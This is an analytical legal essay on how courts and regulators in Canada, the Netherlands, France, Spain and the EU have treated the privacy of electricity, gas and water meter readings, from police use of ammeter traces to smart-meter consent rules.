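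The ammeter measured the current flowing into the house over time, in one-amp steps. *Normative Foundations for Reasonable Expectations of Privacy* (Stewart, 2011) explains that it stayed for five days in a transformer box near Gomboc's property but not on it. Police hoped it would show the 12- or 18-hour lighting cycle of a cannabis farm, according to DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada considers privacy of utility customer data*. Enmax reported that the readings did not look like ordinary household use. Police used this evidence and their own observations to get a search warrant, and found marijuana plants in the house and bags of harvested marijuana in the freezer.

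The prosecution conceded at trial that, without the trace, the other observations would not have justified a warrant. Before the Supreme Court ruled, York University's *Gomboc* (2010) pointed out that the case also differed from *Plant* because the readings were far more detailed than monthly billing records and the company had collected them specifically to help the police.

The trial judge admitted the evidence and convicted Gomboc, but Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two votes to one. Justice Peter Martin worried that police could otherwise recruit anyone with limited access to a home, for example by asking a postman to look through the windows or a cable company to report what its subscribers watch.

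### A majority without a majority opinion

In *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges voted to restore the conviction but disagreed on why.

| Judges | What the trace revealed | Effect of Alberta's disclosure rule | Was there a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deschamps, Charron, Rothstein, Cromwell | Electricity consumption, nothing intimate | One factor against privacy | No |
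| Abella, Binnie, LeBel | Activity inside the home | Decisive | No |
| McLachlin, Fish | Activity inside the home, including daily routines | Did not remove the expectation of privacy | Yes |

Nobody disputed that the ammeter recorded only the pattern of electricity use, or that this pattern indicated fairly reliably whether someone was growing marijuana.

Justice Marie Deschamps wrote that the device "reveals nothing but one particular piece of information: the consumption of electricity", as quoted in Electricity Forum's *Court OKs monitoring of grow-op power usage*. She accepted that privacy in the home is important, but thought this should not "inflate the actual impact of the search". Police wanted the trace to find out what someone was doing inside the house, which is hard to reconcile with her description. They would also get the same kind of trace from an innocent household, which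 weakens the possible defence that running grow lamps isn't an intimate activity. Stewart argues that section 8 protects places where crimes happen in order to keep lawful activity there free from uncontrolled surveillance.

Justice Rosalie Abella thought the trace allowed a "strong and reliable inference" about what was happening in the home. She thought it was legitimate to worry that police could use the device without a judge's approval. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish went further in their dissent, writing that an analyst could make an informed prediction about whether anyone was home, when the occupants went to bed and got up, and which appliances they were using.

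The first two of these predictions are plausible with five days of readings, but the third is harder to make. On a 120-volt Canadian circuit, one amp is 120 watts, so the ammeter might miss a lamp or a small television, and larger appliances can be difficult to tell apart. The dissenters' argument did not depend on the third prediction, because sleeping hours and absences are private enough to support it.

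### The customer who did not object

An Alberta regulation let electricity companies give customer information to an officer investigating an offence if this was "not contrary to the express request of the customer". Gomboc had never asked Enmax to keep his information confidential.

Deschamps treated this as one of several facts that made Gomboc's expectation of privacy unreasonable. She added that Enmax could have installed the ammeter on its own initiative and passed on the results, so it made no difference that police had asked first. Abella considered the regulation decisive. Gomboc could have removed the company's authority to disclose the data by requesting confidentiality, and because he had not, she concluded that he lost any expectation of privacy he might otherwise have had. She left open whether the regulation was constitutional because his lawyers had not challenged it.

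The dissenters replied that an average person who signs up for electricity can't be expected to know the details of complex regulations, particularly when not knowing them would mean losing a constitutional right. They also denied that the regulation gave utilities a broad power to spy on customers for the police. Seaman suggests a future defendant could argue that the regulation is invalid because the purposes of the Electric Utilities Act concern matters such as an efficient grid and fair competition, not criminal investigations.

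Abella has a point that Albertans had a better choice than Naperville's residents, since they could ask to keep their data private without losing their electricity. But customers who didn't know they could ask hadn't chosen to give up that option. The regulation also covered the disclosure of customer information, whereas Enmax had created new information because police wanted it. Deschamps answers that the company could have done this anyway, but that doesn't explain why a rule about disclosure should authorise it.

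*Gomboc* is therefore a weaker precedent than a decision with seven votes would usually be. Stewart notes that the Court might have divided five to four the other way on slightly different facts. If Gomboc had asked for confidentiality, Abella's group would probably have joined the dissenters.

### Orlandis-Habsburgo: when the utility's own documents promise confidentiality

Smart meters made the question more pressing because a utility no longer needed to send someone out with an ammeter. A column on aaron.ca noted that Ontario's smart meters did the same job, and predicted that someone would invoke *Gomboc* if police there obtained the meters' data without a warrant.

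*R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo* (2017) was a dispute about consumption data. An employee responsible for protecting an Ontario utility's revenue monitored customers' data for suspicious patterns and routinely told police when he thought he had found a cannabis farm. Energy Regulation Quarterly's *Ontario Court of Appeal Clarifies Privacy Obligations for Utilities* describes how this became a "usual practice". Sometimes the utility volunteered data, and sometimes police asked for it, often without a court order. Police then requested more details, which the utility always supplied. Police used such data to get a warrant for a rented house, where they found marijuana plants.

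The trial judge held that the data did not touch the tenants' biographical core, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Aird & Berlis' *Ontario Court of Appeal Established New Privacy Rights* quotes Justice Doherty as writing that section 8 can, depending on all the circumstances, protect data "capable of supporting inferences that certain activities are going on inside a home". He therefore treated the inference as part of what police had obtained, as Abella had in *Gomboc*.

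A provincial court could not overrule *Gomboc*, so it relied on differences between the rules for utilities in Alberta and Ontario. Alberta's regulation allowed disclosure unless the customer objected. The Ontario utility's licence barred it from using customer information for a new purpose without written consent, and its privacy policy described using personal information to provide its services, with six exceptions. An industry code allowed the utility to tell police about possible unauthorised electricity use, but the court did not think these documents as a whole undermined the tenants' expectation of privacy.

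The court also considered exceptions in two privacy statutes that allow personal information to be given to police without consent. It read the exceptions narrowly and held that they did not permit a standing arrangement to pass on anything that might interest the police. A utility could still report a customer on its own initiative, but only after deciding independently that it had reasonable grounds to believe the data related to a crime. A public utility could also respond to a specific request in a particular investigation, but it had to make its own informed decision. Sacramento's utility, by contrast, argued that it was not responsible for making such decisions.

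*Orlandis-Habsburgo* limits much of *Gomboc*'s effect to places with a rule like Alberta's. Under the ruling, customers' protection also depends partly on documents that few of them read. A province might weaken that protection by adopting Alberta's rule, but someone could then challenge the rule's constitutionality, which Gomboc did not do. The tenants gained little from the ruling because the court admitted the evidence, given the state of the law at the time of the search.

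### Surrey: from a list of addresses to a knock at the door

In British Columbia, a 2006 amendment to the Safety Standards Act went further than Ontario's informal arrangement by requiring electricity companies to give municipalities information about residents with certain patterns of power consumption. Municipalities could then notify the police and send safety officers to inspect the homes, according to *Arkinstall v. The City of Surrey*, a case page from the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which intervened against the law. Residents got 48 hours' notice of inspections.

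Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green lived in Surrey, a city near Vancouver, in a large house with an indoor pool, a steam room, a hot tub, a greenhouse and central air conditioning. Their high electricity use attracted inspectors in 2005, before the new law. The couple denied ever growing marijuana there, and refused to let the inspectors in because police officers had come along without a warrant. CTV News' *Grow ops require warrants for search, court rules* reported that after more than a year of refusals, their power was cut off and they moved to a hotel with their young son.

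In 2008, Justice William Smart of the province's trial court upheld the inspection law but ruled that police needed a warrant to enter, according to the Vancouver Sun's *Police Need Search Warrant For Marijuana Inspections*. Surrey said the officers were there to keep the inspectors safe. Smart replied that officers on a safety team were still police and could use whatever they found for police purposes. He also held that the city had been wrong to cut off the electricity, according to *Judge Warns Cops To Get Warrants*, a newspaper report carried by the Media Awareness Project.

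The Court of Appeal went further in *Arkinstall v. Surrey* in May 2010, striking down the provisions that let the inspectors themselves enter without a warrant. Canadian law does not generally require a judge's approval for regulatory searches, but the court thought this intrusion was too serious to go without it, much as the US Supreme Court had in *Camara*. According to the blog post *Regulatory search may require warrant* (2010), Chief Justice Lance Finch held that reasonable grounds were not enough by themselves, and that officials should have to apply for a warrant and produce some evidence for their belief.

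Finch's declaration concerned "warrantless entry and inspection of residential premises", as quoted in the Media Awareness Project's *Appeal Court Busts Grow-Op Search Law*. It did not prohibit electricity companies from telling cities who used a lot of power. The nearby city of Richmond responded by requiring consent before inspections, and the Richmond Review's *Electrical Safety Checks To Require Prior Consent* (2010) reported that the ruling would not hurt the city's ability to find growers.

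Disclosing the data and entering the home are separate intrusions, and protection against one may do little to prevent the other. A warrant requirement lets a family keep inspectors out, but the city still learns that their consumption is unusual and may share that information with police or cite it when applying for a warrant. In *Gomboc*, police had a warrant to enter the house, but they got it partly by using electricity data they had obtained without one.

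Whether the disclosure is justified also depends on its purpose. A safety inspector has reason to care about very high consumption whatever the cause, since a hot tub can overload bad wiring just as grow lamps can. The same hot tub could mislead police looking for a grow operation. British Columbia's programme would have been easier to defend if the information had stayed with electrical inspectors, but the law let municipalities pass it on.

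### Bykovets and the new weight of inferences

The case that may do most to change how courts treat electricity data was about IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. In 2017, Calgary police were investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store. Moneris, which processed the payments, voluntarily gave them two IP addresses. Police then got a court order requiring the internet provider to name the subscribers, Andrei Bykovets and his father.

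The Supreme Court of Canada held by five votes to four in March 2024 that asking for the IP addresses was itself a search. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis reasoned that police wanted the addresses only for what they could lead to, so a court had to consider everything that such information "tends to reveal". It did not matter that police intended to use the addresses only to get a court order, or whether the addresses had revealed anything private about Bykovets. She also thought that getting a judge's approval would add little to the work police already had to do.

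Justice Suzanne Côté, in dissent, relied on *Gomboc*. She argued that courts may consider only inferences that the evidence supports, and that the evidence in *Gomboc* had shown that the ammeter revealed nothing about intimate activities. An IP address by itself revealed only the user's internet provider, which she considered hardly more private than electricity use. Her account of *Gomboc* follows Deschamps's opinion, which had only four votes. Karakatsanis cited *Plant* for the biographical core but did not mention *Gomboc*. She thought that focusing on the narrowest reading of the expert evidence was unhelpful, and was willing to consider widely known facts about how companies collect and combine data.

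Under this approach, Deschamps's opinion looks vulnerable. A judge would have to ask what detailed electricity readings tend to reveal about households in general, including when people are asleep or away, even if police were looking only for grow lamps. Monthly totals reveal much less, so the result in *Plant* is safer.

*Bykovets* did not overrule *Gomboc*, though, and the Supreme Court of Canada cited both *Gomboc* and *Plant* again in June 2024, in a dispute between a school board and a teachers' union. Much of Karakatsanis's reasoning depends on the internet, where one address can connect a person's purchases, searches and social media accounts, while a meter can't make comparable connections. Her opinion also does not rule out relying on Alberta's disclosure rule. She wrote that people need not become "digital recluses" to keep some privacy, but an Albertan can ask for confidentiality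 without giving up electricity. Even so, police who want a home's interval data would now be wise to get a court order.

*Bykovets* offers businesses less protection. The Court's definition of informational privacy includes the claims of "institutions" as well as individuals, but a company has no intimate lifestyle that its electricity use could reveal. The Canadian electricity cases all concerned homes, and Finch limited his declaration to residential premises.

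## The Netherlands and France: compulsory meters and consent to detailed readings

The Canadian cases began after police or inspectors had obtained a household's electricity data. In the Netherlands and France, the main disputes were about how much data a smart meter should send out of the home, and no court settled them. In 2009, the Dutch Senate made the government abandon a plan for compulsory smart meters. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered three electricity suppliers to change how they asked customers for consent.

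### The Dutch bills of 2008

Two Dutch bills would have put a smart meter in every home. The meters would record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and send the readings to the local network operator. Suppliers would use the data to show customers their consumption, which was supposed to encourage them to save energy. Network operators could also use the meters to detect fraud and to cut off a home's supply remotely. Refusing a meter would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison, according to *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* by the Tilburg University legal scholars Cuijpers and Koops (2012).

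The government presented the bills partly as implementing a 2006 EU directive on energy efficiency. The directive required member states to make meters available that show customers how much energy they use and when. It set no interval between readings and did not explicitly oblige customers to accept a meter, so the Dutch government had chosen both disputed features, the reading interval and the obligation to accept a meter. The government wanted a meter in every home because it expected a commercial rollout to reach only 30% to 35% of small customers, and it thought some public benefits, such as a reliable supply, required full coverage.

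In June 2008, the Dutch data protection authority objected that suppliers would get 15-minute readings without the customer's consent. The minister of economic affairs changed the plan so that suppliers would need explicit consent for any readings more frequent than daily. Network operators would still collect 15-minute readings from every home, and suppliers would still get daily totals. The authority accepted this as compatible with the national data protection act, and the lower house passed both bills in July.

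### The necessity argument

The Dutch consumers' association thought the authority had considered only part of the problem, and commissioned a study of the bills under Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects the home and family life as well as personal data. In the study, *Het wetsvoorstel 'slimme meters'*, Cuijpers and Koops (2008) quickly concluded that the meters would interfere with privacy, that the interference would have a basis in legislation, and that saving energy served the country's economic well-being. The remaining part of the test was whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

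The scholars began with how much the readings would reveal. Readings taken every fifteen minutes reflect a household's daily routine. The scholars also suggested that high electricity use at night could indicate a waterbed, and that a person living alone who came home late on Friday and used a lot of energy the next morning might have had a guest in the shower. These guesses are shaky, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Even daily totals can show that a house is empty, which would be useful to a burglar.

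They then asked whether the meters would save energy. The minister had cited research by Sarah Darby of Oxford University, in which savings ranged from nothing to 15%. But the minister had also told parliament that savings were largest, at 5% to 15%, when people could see their current use and its cost on a display at home. The Dutch plan would send the data to the network operator for customers to view on a web page. The government's best evidence therefore supported a home display, which could work without any detailed readings leaving the house.

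The plan's other aims did not justify it either. Remote readings would save the cost of sending someone to each home, but Cuijpers and Koops did not consider efficient administration a pressing social need. They accepted that fighting fraud could be one, but the government had not shown how common energy fraud was. Nor had it explained how often a large outage would require network operators to disconnect homes remotely.

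Finally, they looked for less intrusive alternatives. The government could offer smart meters to people who wanted them, install displays, send itemised bills, or rely on anonymised statistics and temporary measurements. Voluntary meters might save more energy than compulsory ones, because people who cared about their consumption would choose them. In other homes, a smart meter would mostly add its own electricity use. The scholars admitted that a display alone would not help a network operator detect fraud or manage an outage, but neither task required collecting every household's 15-minute readings.

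They reached a separate conclusion on each part of the plan:

| Part of the plan | Conclusion under Article 8 |
|---|---|
| Sending 15-minute electricity and hourly gas readings to network operators | Violation |
| Sending daily readings to network operators and suppliers | Violation |
| Making every household accept a smart meter | Violation |
| Switching supply on and off remotely | Too little evidence to decide |
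| Detecting fraud remotely | Too little evidence to decide |
| Giving readings to other companies with the customer's informed consent | No violation in itself |

The Seventh Circuit skipped this inquiry in *Naperville*. But a European court might have been more lenient with the Dutch government than Cuijpers and Koops were. They applied a strict necessity test, though they acknowledged that the Strasbourg court often uses a looser one, for example for camera surveillance and identity checks. They argued that a government should hold itself to the strict standard when it designs a policy. That is good advice for a parliament, but applying the strict standard makes their study a less reliable prediction of how a court would rule.

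The lawyers Rainer Knyrim and Gerald Trieb were more sympathetic to compulsion. They argued that smart metering makes economic sense only if the vast majority of homes take part, so a legal obligation might be the clearest way to introduce it. Cuijpers and Koops replied in 2012 that economic benefits don't necessarily outweigh privacy, and that each country would have to prove its own case.

The study also considered how officials might use the data. Dutch prosecutors could already demand stored meter readings relevant to a criminal investigation from network operators. In some cases, with a judge's authorisation, they could also obtain a home's future readings in real time. In 2004 and 2005, municipalities and benefits agencies in one Dutch province had matched their files with a water company's records to look for benefit fraud. If network operators began to store 15-minute readings from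 every home, these methods would reveal much more.

### The Senate's refusal and the revised law

The Dutch Senate cannot amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one unless the minister promises a second bill that changes the first. On 7 April 2009, it refused to accept the smart meter legislation without such changes.

Senators were especially alarmed that people could go to prison for refusing a meter. The minister said she would handle refusals "in a practical way", but did not rule out prosecutions. She had told the senators that the data protection authority had checked the bills against Article 8, when it had checked them only against the national data protection act. According to a document published by the Senate (Eerste Kamer), the government itself did not regard the expected energy saving of 2% as firm.

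The Senate's decision was legislative and doesn't bind any court. No judge decided whether compulsory smart meters violated Article 8. The Tilburg study, which helped to persuade parliament, was a legal opinion commissioned by one side of the debate.

The Senate accepted the legislation in February 2011, after the government removed the penalty and gave households four options. They could keep a traditional meter, take a smart meter and tell the network operator not to read it, accept a standard set of readings, or consent to more detailed ones. The standard readings were taken once a year for the annual bill, every two months for a consumption summary, and whenever the customer moved house or changed supplier. Network operators could also take readings they needed for technical management. They needed the customer's consent for any other daily or 15-minute readings, and the customer could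 withdraw that consent at any time.

Cuijpers and Koops thought this version was probably closer to what Article 8 requires, though they did not assess it in full. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a computer scientist at Radboud University, questioned whether the law improved privacy and argued that households should have to opt in to smart metering rather than opt out. Radboud University reported in 2023 that the vast majority of households had a smart meter.

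### The Dutch rules in 2026

A new Energy Act ended Dutch households' right to keep a traditional meter on 1 January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the network operators' association, explained that a meter must now separately measure the electricity a customer takes from the grid and what they feed into it, for example from solar panels. A customer whose meter can't do this must have it replaced. If the customer doesn't let the network operator install a suitable meter, the operator must give their details to a government inspectorate, according to Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2025), the published papers on a decree under the act.

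Customers can still prevent remote readings. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Van den Berg and Hermans, 2026), a written exchange, climate minister Hermans told member of parliament Van den Berg that people who object to the new meters can ask for the smart meter's communications to be switched off or choose a digital meter that does not communicate. In either case, they must send their readings to the supplier themselves. The Energy Act also allows suppliers and other service providers to see consumption data only with the customer's permission, according to *Energy Act (Energiewet)*, a guide by the law firm Law & More.

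The new obligation is easier to defend than the 2008 plan because it fits its purpose more closely. If a meter doesn't record how much solar power a home supplies, the network operator can't work it out, so a voluntary display would not be an adequate substitute. But the operator needs only separate totals for this purpose, and the law does not make households send readings every 15 minutes to provide them.

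### Daily and half-hourly readings in France

France's smart meter is called Linky. Enedis, the company that operates the electricity distribution network, began installing it at the end of 2015 and planned to have 35 million in place by 2021. French rules focus on who may collect which readings, as CNIL's *EDF et ENGIE* (2020) explains:

| Readings | Enedis, the network operator | The customer's electricity supplier |
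|---|---|---|
| Monthly | By default | Allowed for billing |
| Daily | By default | With consent |
| Hourly or half-hourly | With consent, or occasionally when needed for its public service tasks | With consent |

The CNIL treats half-hourly readings more strictly because they can reveal when people get up and go to bed, when they are away, and possibly how many live in a home. Enedis can sometimes collect these readings without asking, because its public service tasks include maintaining the network and connecting renewable energy. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the meter itself stores an hourly load curve unless the customer objects, but cannot send it to Enedis or anyone else without express consent.

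The CNIL says that suppliers can bill customers using monthly data, which weakens the case for collecting daily totals by default. The government, in another reply published by the Assemblée nationale, said that Enedis needed the daily totals to calculate consumption and bill customers. The CNIL instead explains them as a free service that lets people look up their past consumption. People who never look at this history get little in return for their data. Cuijpers and Koops had found the compulsory collection of daily readings unnecessary in the Netherlands, partly because people could see their consumption on a display at home.

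### Direct Energie: consent to something else

In March 2018, the CNIL gave the supplier Direct Energie three months to change how it collected Linky data. The company had asked customers to agree to the activation of the meter and the collection of their detailed readings together, but Enedis was going to activate the meter whatever they answered. According to Mole's *GDPR and smart meters*, the CNIL concluded that customers were under a "false impression" that they were choosing whether to activate the meter, when they were agreeing only to share their data.

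Direct Energie also told customers that the readings would make their bills more accurate, although it offered no tariff based on hourly consumption. It did not tell them how often it would receive readings, and it informed them about daily data but never asked for their consent, according to *Les compteurs Linky*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

A company without valid consent can try to rely on another legal basis. The CNIL considered and rejected two. Direct Energie did not need half-hourly readings to perform its contracts, because it billed customers monthly. It also could not rely on its legitimate interests, because collecting such intrusive data automatically disregarded the customers' interests, particularly when no tariff depended on it.

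The CNIL decided the case under pre-GDPR French law, which had consent requirements similar to the GDPR's. Direct Energie could have been fined up to €3 million if it had not complied. The CNIL later closed the case.

### EDF and Engie: one box for several uses

The CNIL inspected two larger suppliers, EDF and Engie, in early 2019. It issued formal notices on 31 December and made them public in February 2020. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The CNIL found that the consent each company collected through its checkbox was neither specific nor sufficiently informed.

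EDF's customers could tick a single box to authorise the collection of "My daily electricity consumption (every 30 minutes)", their consumption history and their maximum power. According to Marolleau (2020) in *GDPR and Linky meters*, the tick covered three uses: displaying daily consumption, displaying half-hourly consumption, and giving personalised advice on saving energy. Engie used one box for the first two uses. The consent was not specific because a customer might want to see daily totals without giving the supplier 48 readings a day, or want the readings without the advice.

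The consent was not sufficiently informed either. EDF used "daily" and "every 30 minutes" as if they meant the same thing, and Engie did not clearly explain the difference between a daily reading and a load curve. A customer could read either company's request carefully and still not understand how much more the half-hourly data would reveal.

The CNIL also objected to how long the companies kept the data. EDF kept daily and half-hourly readings in its working database for five years after a contract ended, although it needed neither for monthly billing. Engie kept monthly readings in its working database for three years after a contract ended, then archived them for another eight. Engie could keep former customers' contact details for three years for marketing, but it did not need their old consumption data for that.

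Both companies had three months to comply, but the CNIL gave EDF more time because of the pandemic. It closed the EDF case in February 2021. EDF's customers could now agree to daily readings without also agreeing to half-hourly ones, according to the CNIL's *Compteurs communicants LINKY* (2021). The CNIL's closing letter, *Clôture de la décision n°2019-035 du 31 décembre 2019* (2021), states that EDF would collect only monthly data from customers who ticked nothing.

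If customers refused consent under the new system or did not respond, EDF also erased the daily and half-hourly data it had recorded on them before the notice. It now keeps daily readings for three years and half-hourly readings for two, which is about 35,000 half-hourly readings per home. Customers have to agree separately to the half-hourly readings. The CNIL did not fine EDF, but warned that it could begin sanction proceedings if the problems recurred.

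### French rules since 2021

France does not appear to have made half-hourly collection the general default since then. A decree published in May (Journal officiel, 2026) lets Enedis collect half-hourly readings and send them to EDF, but only for customers taking part in a tariff experiment. The energy regulator CRE's document on access to meter data, apparently from July 2026, still lists local storage as the default and covers collection by the network operator separately.

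The experiment shows how the case for detailed readings could become stronger. EDF uses the readings to calculate what participants gain or lose by responding to price signals, so it has the billing reason that Direct Energie lacked. If such tariffs become common, suppliers elsewhere in the EU may argue that they need half-hourly readings to perform the contract and don't have to ask for separate consent. In France, suppliers making that argument would also face consumer rules that let customers refuse the collection of their load curve.

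### Refusing the meter or refusing the readings

Households can easily use the right to refuse a smart meter, and companies would struggle to undermine it. A traditional meter doesn't record 15-minute readings, so no one can leak them, keep them too long or hand them to a prosecutor. But people who refuse a smart meter give up its benefits. They can also lose the right to refuse when the grid needs a function that old meters lack, as happened in the Netherlands.

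Requiring consent for finer readings lets people accept the meter but limit the data they share. For example, they can see daily totals without sharing half-hourly readings, a choice that a right to refuse the meter doesn't give them. However, this depends on companies asking honestly and on a regulator checking that they do. All three French suppliers failed to ask properly. EDF did not erase the affected data until October and November 2020, more than a year and a half after the CNIL inspected the company in March 2019.

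The default matters too, because many people never make a choice. An EDF customer who ticks no boxes shares only monthly data with the company. In Canada, Gomboc lost partly because he had never asked his electricity company for confidentiality. The Dutch law of 2011 offered both kinds of control, and the limits on standard readings protected people who accepted a smart meter but made no further choice.

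The Seventh Circuit remarked that Naperville could have avoided its dispute by giving residents a genuine opportunity to consent, and the CNIL's decisions also suggest what that could involve. Under the CNIL's standards, the city would have had to tell residents how often it took readings, let them accept the meter without the detailed data, and ask separately about each use, and it could not have relied on a sentence in the terms of service.

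The Dutch and French arguments don't easily apply to a data centre, because Cuijpers and Koops relied heavily on the protection of the home and family life, and the CNIL on what readings reveal about people's daily habits.

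## Spain and Switzerland: when top courts protect meter readings

Legislators and a regulator settled the Dutch and French disputes, but the highest courts in Spain and Switzerland have ruled on detailed meter readings. A Spanish electricity company objected to sending every small customer's hourly readings to the national grid operator, and a Swiss villager objected to a water meter that stored eight months of hourly values. Both courts held that the readings were personal data, but the company lost its case and the villager largely won his.

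### Spain: hourly readings under a code

In June 2015, Spain's secretary of state for energy approved new procedures for handling readings from customers with a contracted power of 15 kilowatts or less, a group that includes most households. Distributors, the companies that run local networks and read the meters, had to send each customer's hourly load curve to Red Eléctrica de España, the national grid operator. Each curve came with a code of 20 to 22 characters that identified the supply point, but no name or address.

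Iberdrola Distribución, one of the distributors, asked the courts to annul the procedures. It said distributors had previously sent only combined figures, which revealed nothing about any one customer. Red Eléctrica replied that older rules had already required the detailed data. Iberdrola was defending its customers' privacy even though it held both their readings and their names itself. The state's lawyers argued that once Iberdrola had sent the data, what happened to it was no longer the company's concern.

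The Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ruled against Iberdrola in March 2018. It concluded that the grid operator was receiving anonymous data, because the codes themselves do not reveal who the customers are. Only a separate database connects the codes to customers' names and addresses, and the distributors keep that database, which the operator cannot access. The court did not think the operator's power to inspect meters changed this. It added that even if the operator could identify customers indirectly, that would be a proportionate sacrifice given the operator's responsibilities.

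### From a code to a front door

Iberdrola appealed. In *Sentencia 1062/2019, de 12 de julio de 2019* (2019), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) agreed that the code did not directly identify anyone, but held that customers were still identifiable. It relied on a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about IP addresses, which held that data can be personal even if no single organisation holds everything needed to identify someone. Under that ruling, a court must consider the means that someone could reasonably use to identify a person, but can disregard those that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

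The grid operator had a legal way to find out who a customer was. The ministry or the energy regulator could ask it to check how distributors were reading particular meters. The operator could then request information about those supply points, which the distributors had to provide within 30 days, and inspect the meters on site. It would need the addresses for an inspection, and the judges thought it could then learn who lived there without much difficulty. Iberdrola had suggested checking the letterbox or intercom names, or asking a neighbour.

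The operator had never carried out such an inspection. The Supreme Court considered this irrelevant, because a real possibility of lawfully obtaining the missing information was enough. This test is fairly broad, but under a narrower one, a body could hold hourly records of most homes in the country and data protection law would not apply to them until it wanted to identify someone, which would be odd.

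The court also said the readings matter because someone who can connect them to a customer can learn when that person usually leaves home, returns and goes to bed, whether they use heating or air conditioning, and even whether they live alone. The judges cited no technical evidence for this. Their list matches Iberdrola's own argument except for the point about living alone, which they added. Hourly readings may not show whether someone lives alone, since a single person who works at home may have similar readings to a couple who don't.

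The list also includes the times of greatest activity in a home "or business premises", a phrase the court did not explain. It makes sense for a small shop or workshop run by a self-employed person, which may well have a contract for 15 kilowatts or less, because the readings can reveal that person's working habits. But data about a company alone is not personal data, so the phrase is weak support for a company that wants to keep its load curve private. The case also did not involve large users such as data centres.

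### Why the operator did not need consent

Spain's 1999 data protection law, which still governed the case, generally required a company to get a person's consent before sharing their data with a third party. One exception applied when the person had freely entered a legal relationship that "necessarily" involved such sharing. Even then, the company could share the data only as far as the purpose required.

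Iberdrola argued that the exception did not apply because the operator had previously done its job with combined figures. Customers also did not know, when they signed up for electricity, that the operator would receive their hourly consumption.

The Tribunal Supremo answered that customers have one contract with a supplier and another for access to the network, and that both operate within a system regulated by law. The law makes the grid operator responsible for the national metering system. Individual readings help the operator find faulty meters and irregularities, and it must report fraud to the authorities. Distributors had once sent combined readings, but the judges did not accept that this made individual ones unnecessary, because technical progress now allowed more thorough checks.

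This is the weakest part of the judgment. The exception covered only necessary sharing, but the court mostly showed that the readings were useful. It did not ask whether the operator could check a sample of meters, or request individual readings only when the combined figures looked wrong. Cuijpers and Koops had asked similar questions about the Dutch bills.

The judges also relied heavily on the fact that distributors reveal addresses only for specific investigations. This is a valuable safeguard, but the judges had just held that the readings were personal data before any inspection took place, so they also needed to justify the routine transfer of everyone's readings. They did so only briefly, in their remarks about the operator's general duties.

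Iberdrola therefore won the argument about personal data but lost the appeal. Red Eléctrica can receive hourly readings without asking customers, whereas French distribution operators normally need consent for them. The GDPR might have made the case harder for the state. Iberdrola pointed out that under current Spanish law, a legal obligation or public task can justify using personal data only if it is based on a statute or an EU rule. It said the duty to send individual load curves came only from an administrative decision. The court decided the case under the older law, so it did not have to resolve this.

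### Gas meters and an easier route to a name

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied the Supreme Court's ruling to gas in a report on a draft government order. The order would introduce smart meters for gas customers who use up to 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Citing the ruling, the AEPD (2026) concluded that a load curve is personal data when it comes with a supply-point code.

Its case was stronger than Iberdrola's had been. An electricity supplier cannot look up the names of other suppliers' customers, but every registered gas supplier has free access to the distributors' databases, which show the customer's name and address for each code and whether the property is their usual home. A gas supplier that obtained a coded load curve could therefore identify the customer without inspecting anything.

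The report refers throughout to hourly load curves, although the draft's minimum specification only required meters to measure daily consumption and store at least 65 days of it. The AEPD's point about identifiability also applies to daily totals, but its description of how much the meters reveal fits hourly readings better.

The AEPD thought some uses of the data did not require consent. Gas distributors can collect the readings without asking because the law obliges them to measure consumption. The draft would have required the customer's own supplier to get express consent, but the AEPD advised using another legal basis where possible. Consent is valid only if a customer can refuse without suffering for it, which is doubtful if the supplier needs the data to provide the service. For anyone else, such as a rival supplier, the AEPD supported requiring consent because sharing a load curve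 is so invasive. It had taken the same view of electricity data in 2015.

The draft also let public bodies request anonymised consumption data if distributors combined it at least to the level of a census section, a small statistical area. The AEPD thought this fixed rule was insufficient. Distributors would still have to assess whether someone could identify individual customers, and if someone did, the distributor would have disclosed personal data unlawfully. This seems right, because individual customers are easier to identify in an area with very few gas customers.

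### Coded data in the hands of someone who can't decode it

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice later clarified how the law treats an organisation that holds coded data but can't identify anyone from it. The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could connect the codes to names.

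Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that Deloitte had not received personal data, and a lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision.

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), coded data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the code effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty arose when the SRB collected their comments, and the SRB knew who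 they were.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach, meaning that the same file can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but under that regulation courts should interpret provisions that match the GDPR's in the same way.

The ruling doesn't undermine the Spanish judgment. The Supreme Court had already asked what the grid operator in particular could find out, and the operator's inspection powers gave it a lawful route to an address. Deloitte had no access to the SRB's database of names. A researcher who receives coded load curves, with no right to learn which homes they came from, would be in a position much more like Deloitte's:

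| Who holds the coded readings | Route to a customer's identity | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish electricity distributor | Its own database | Yes |
| Spanish grid operator | Address obtained for an inspection | Yes, according to the Tribunal Supremo |
| Spanish gas supplier | Free access to distributors' databases | Yes, according to the AEPD |
| Researcher without access to names or addresses | None, unless the readings themselves give someone away | Possibly not, under *EDPS v SRB* |

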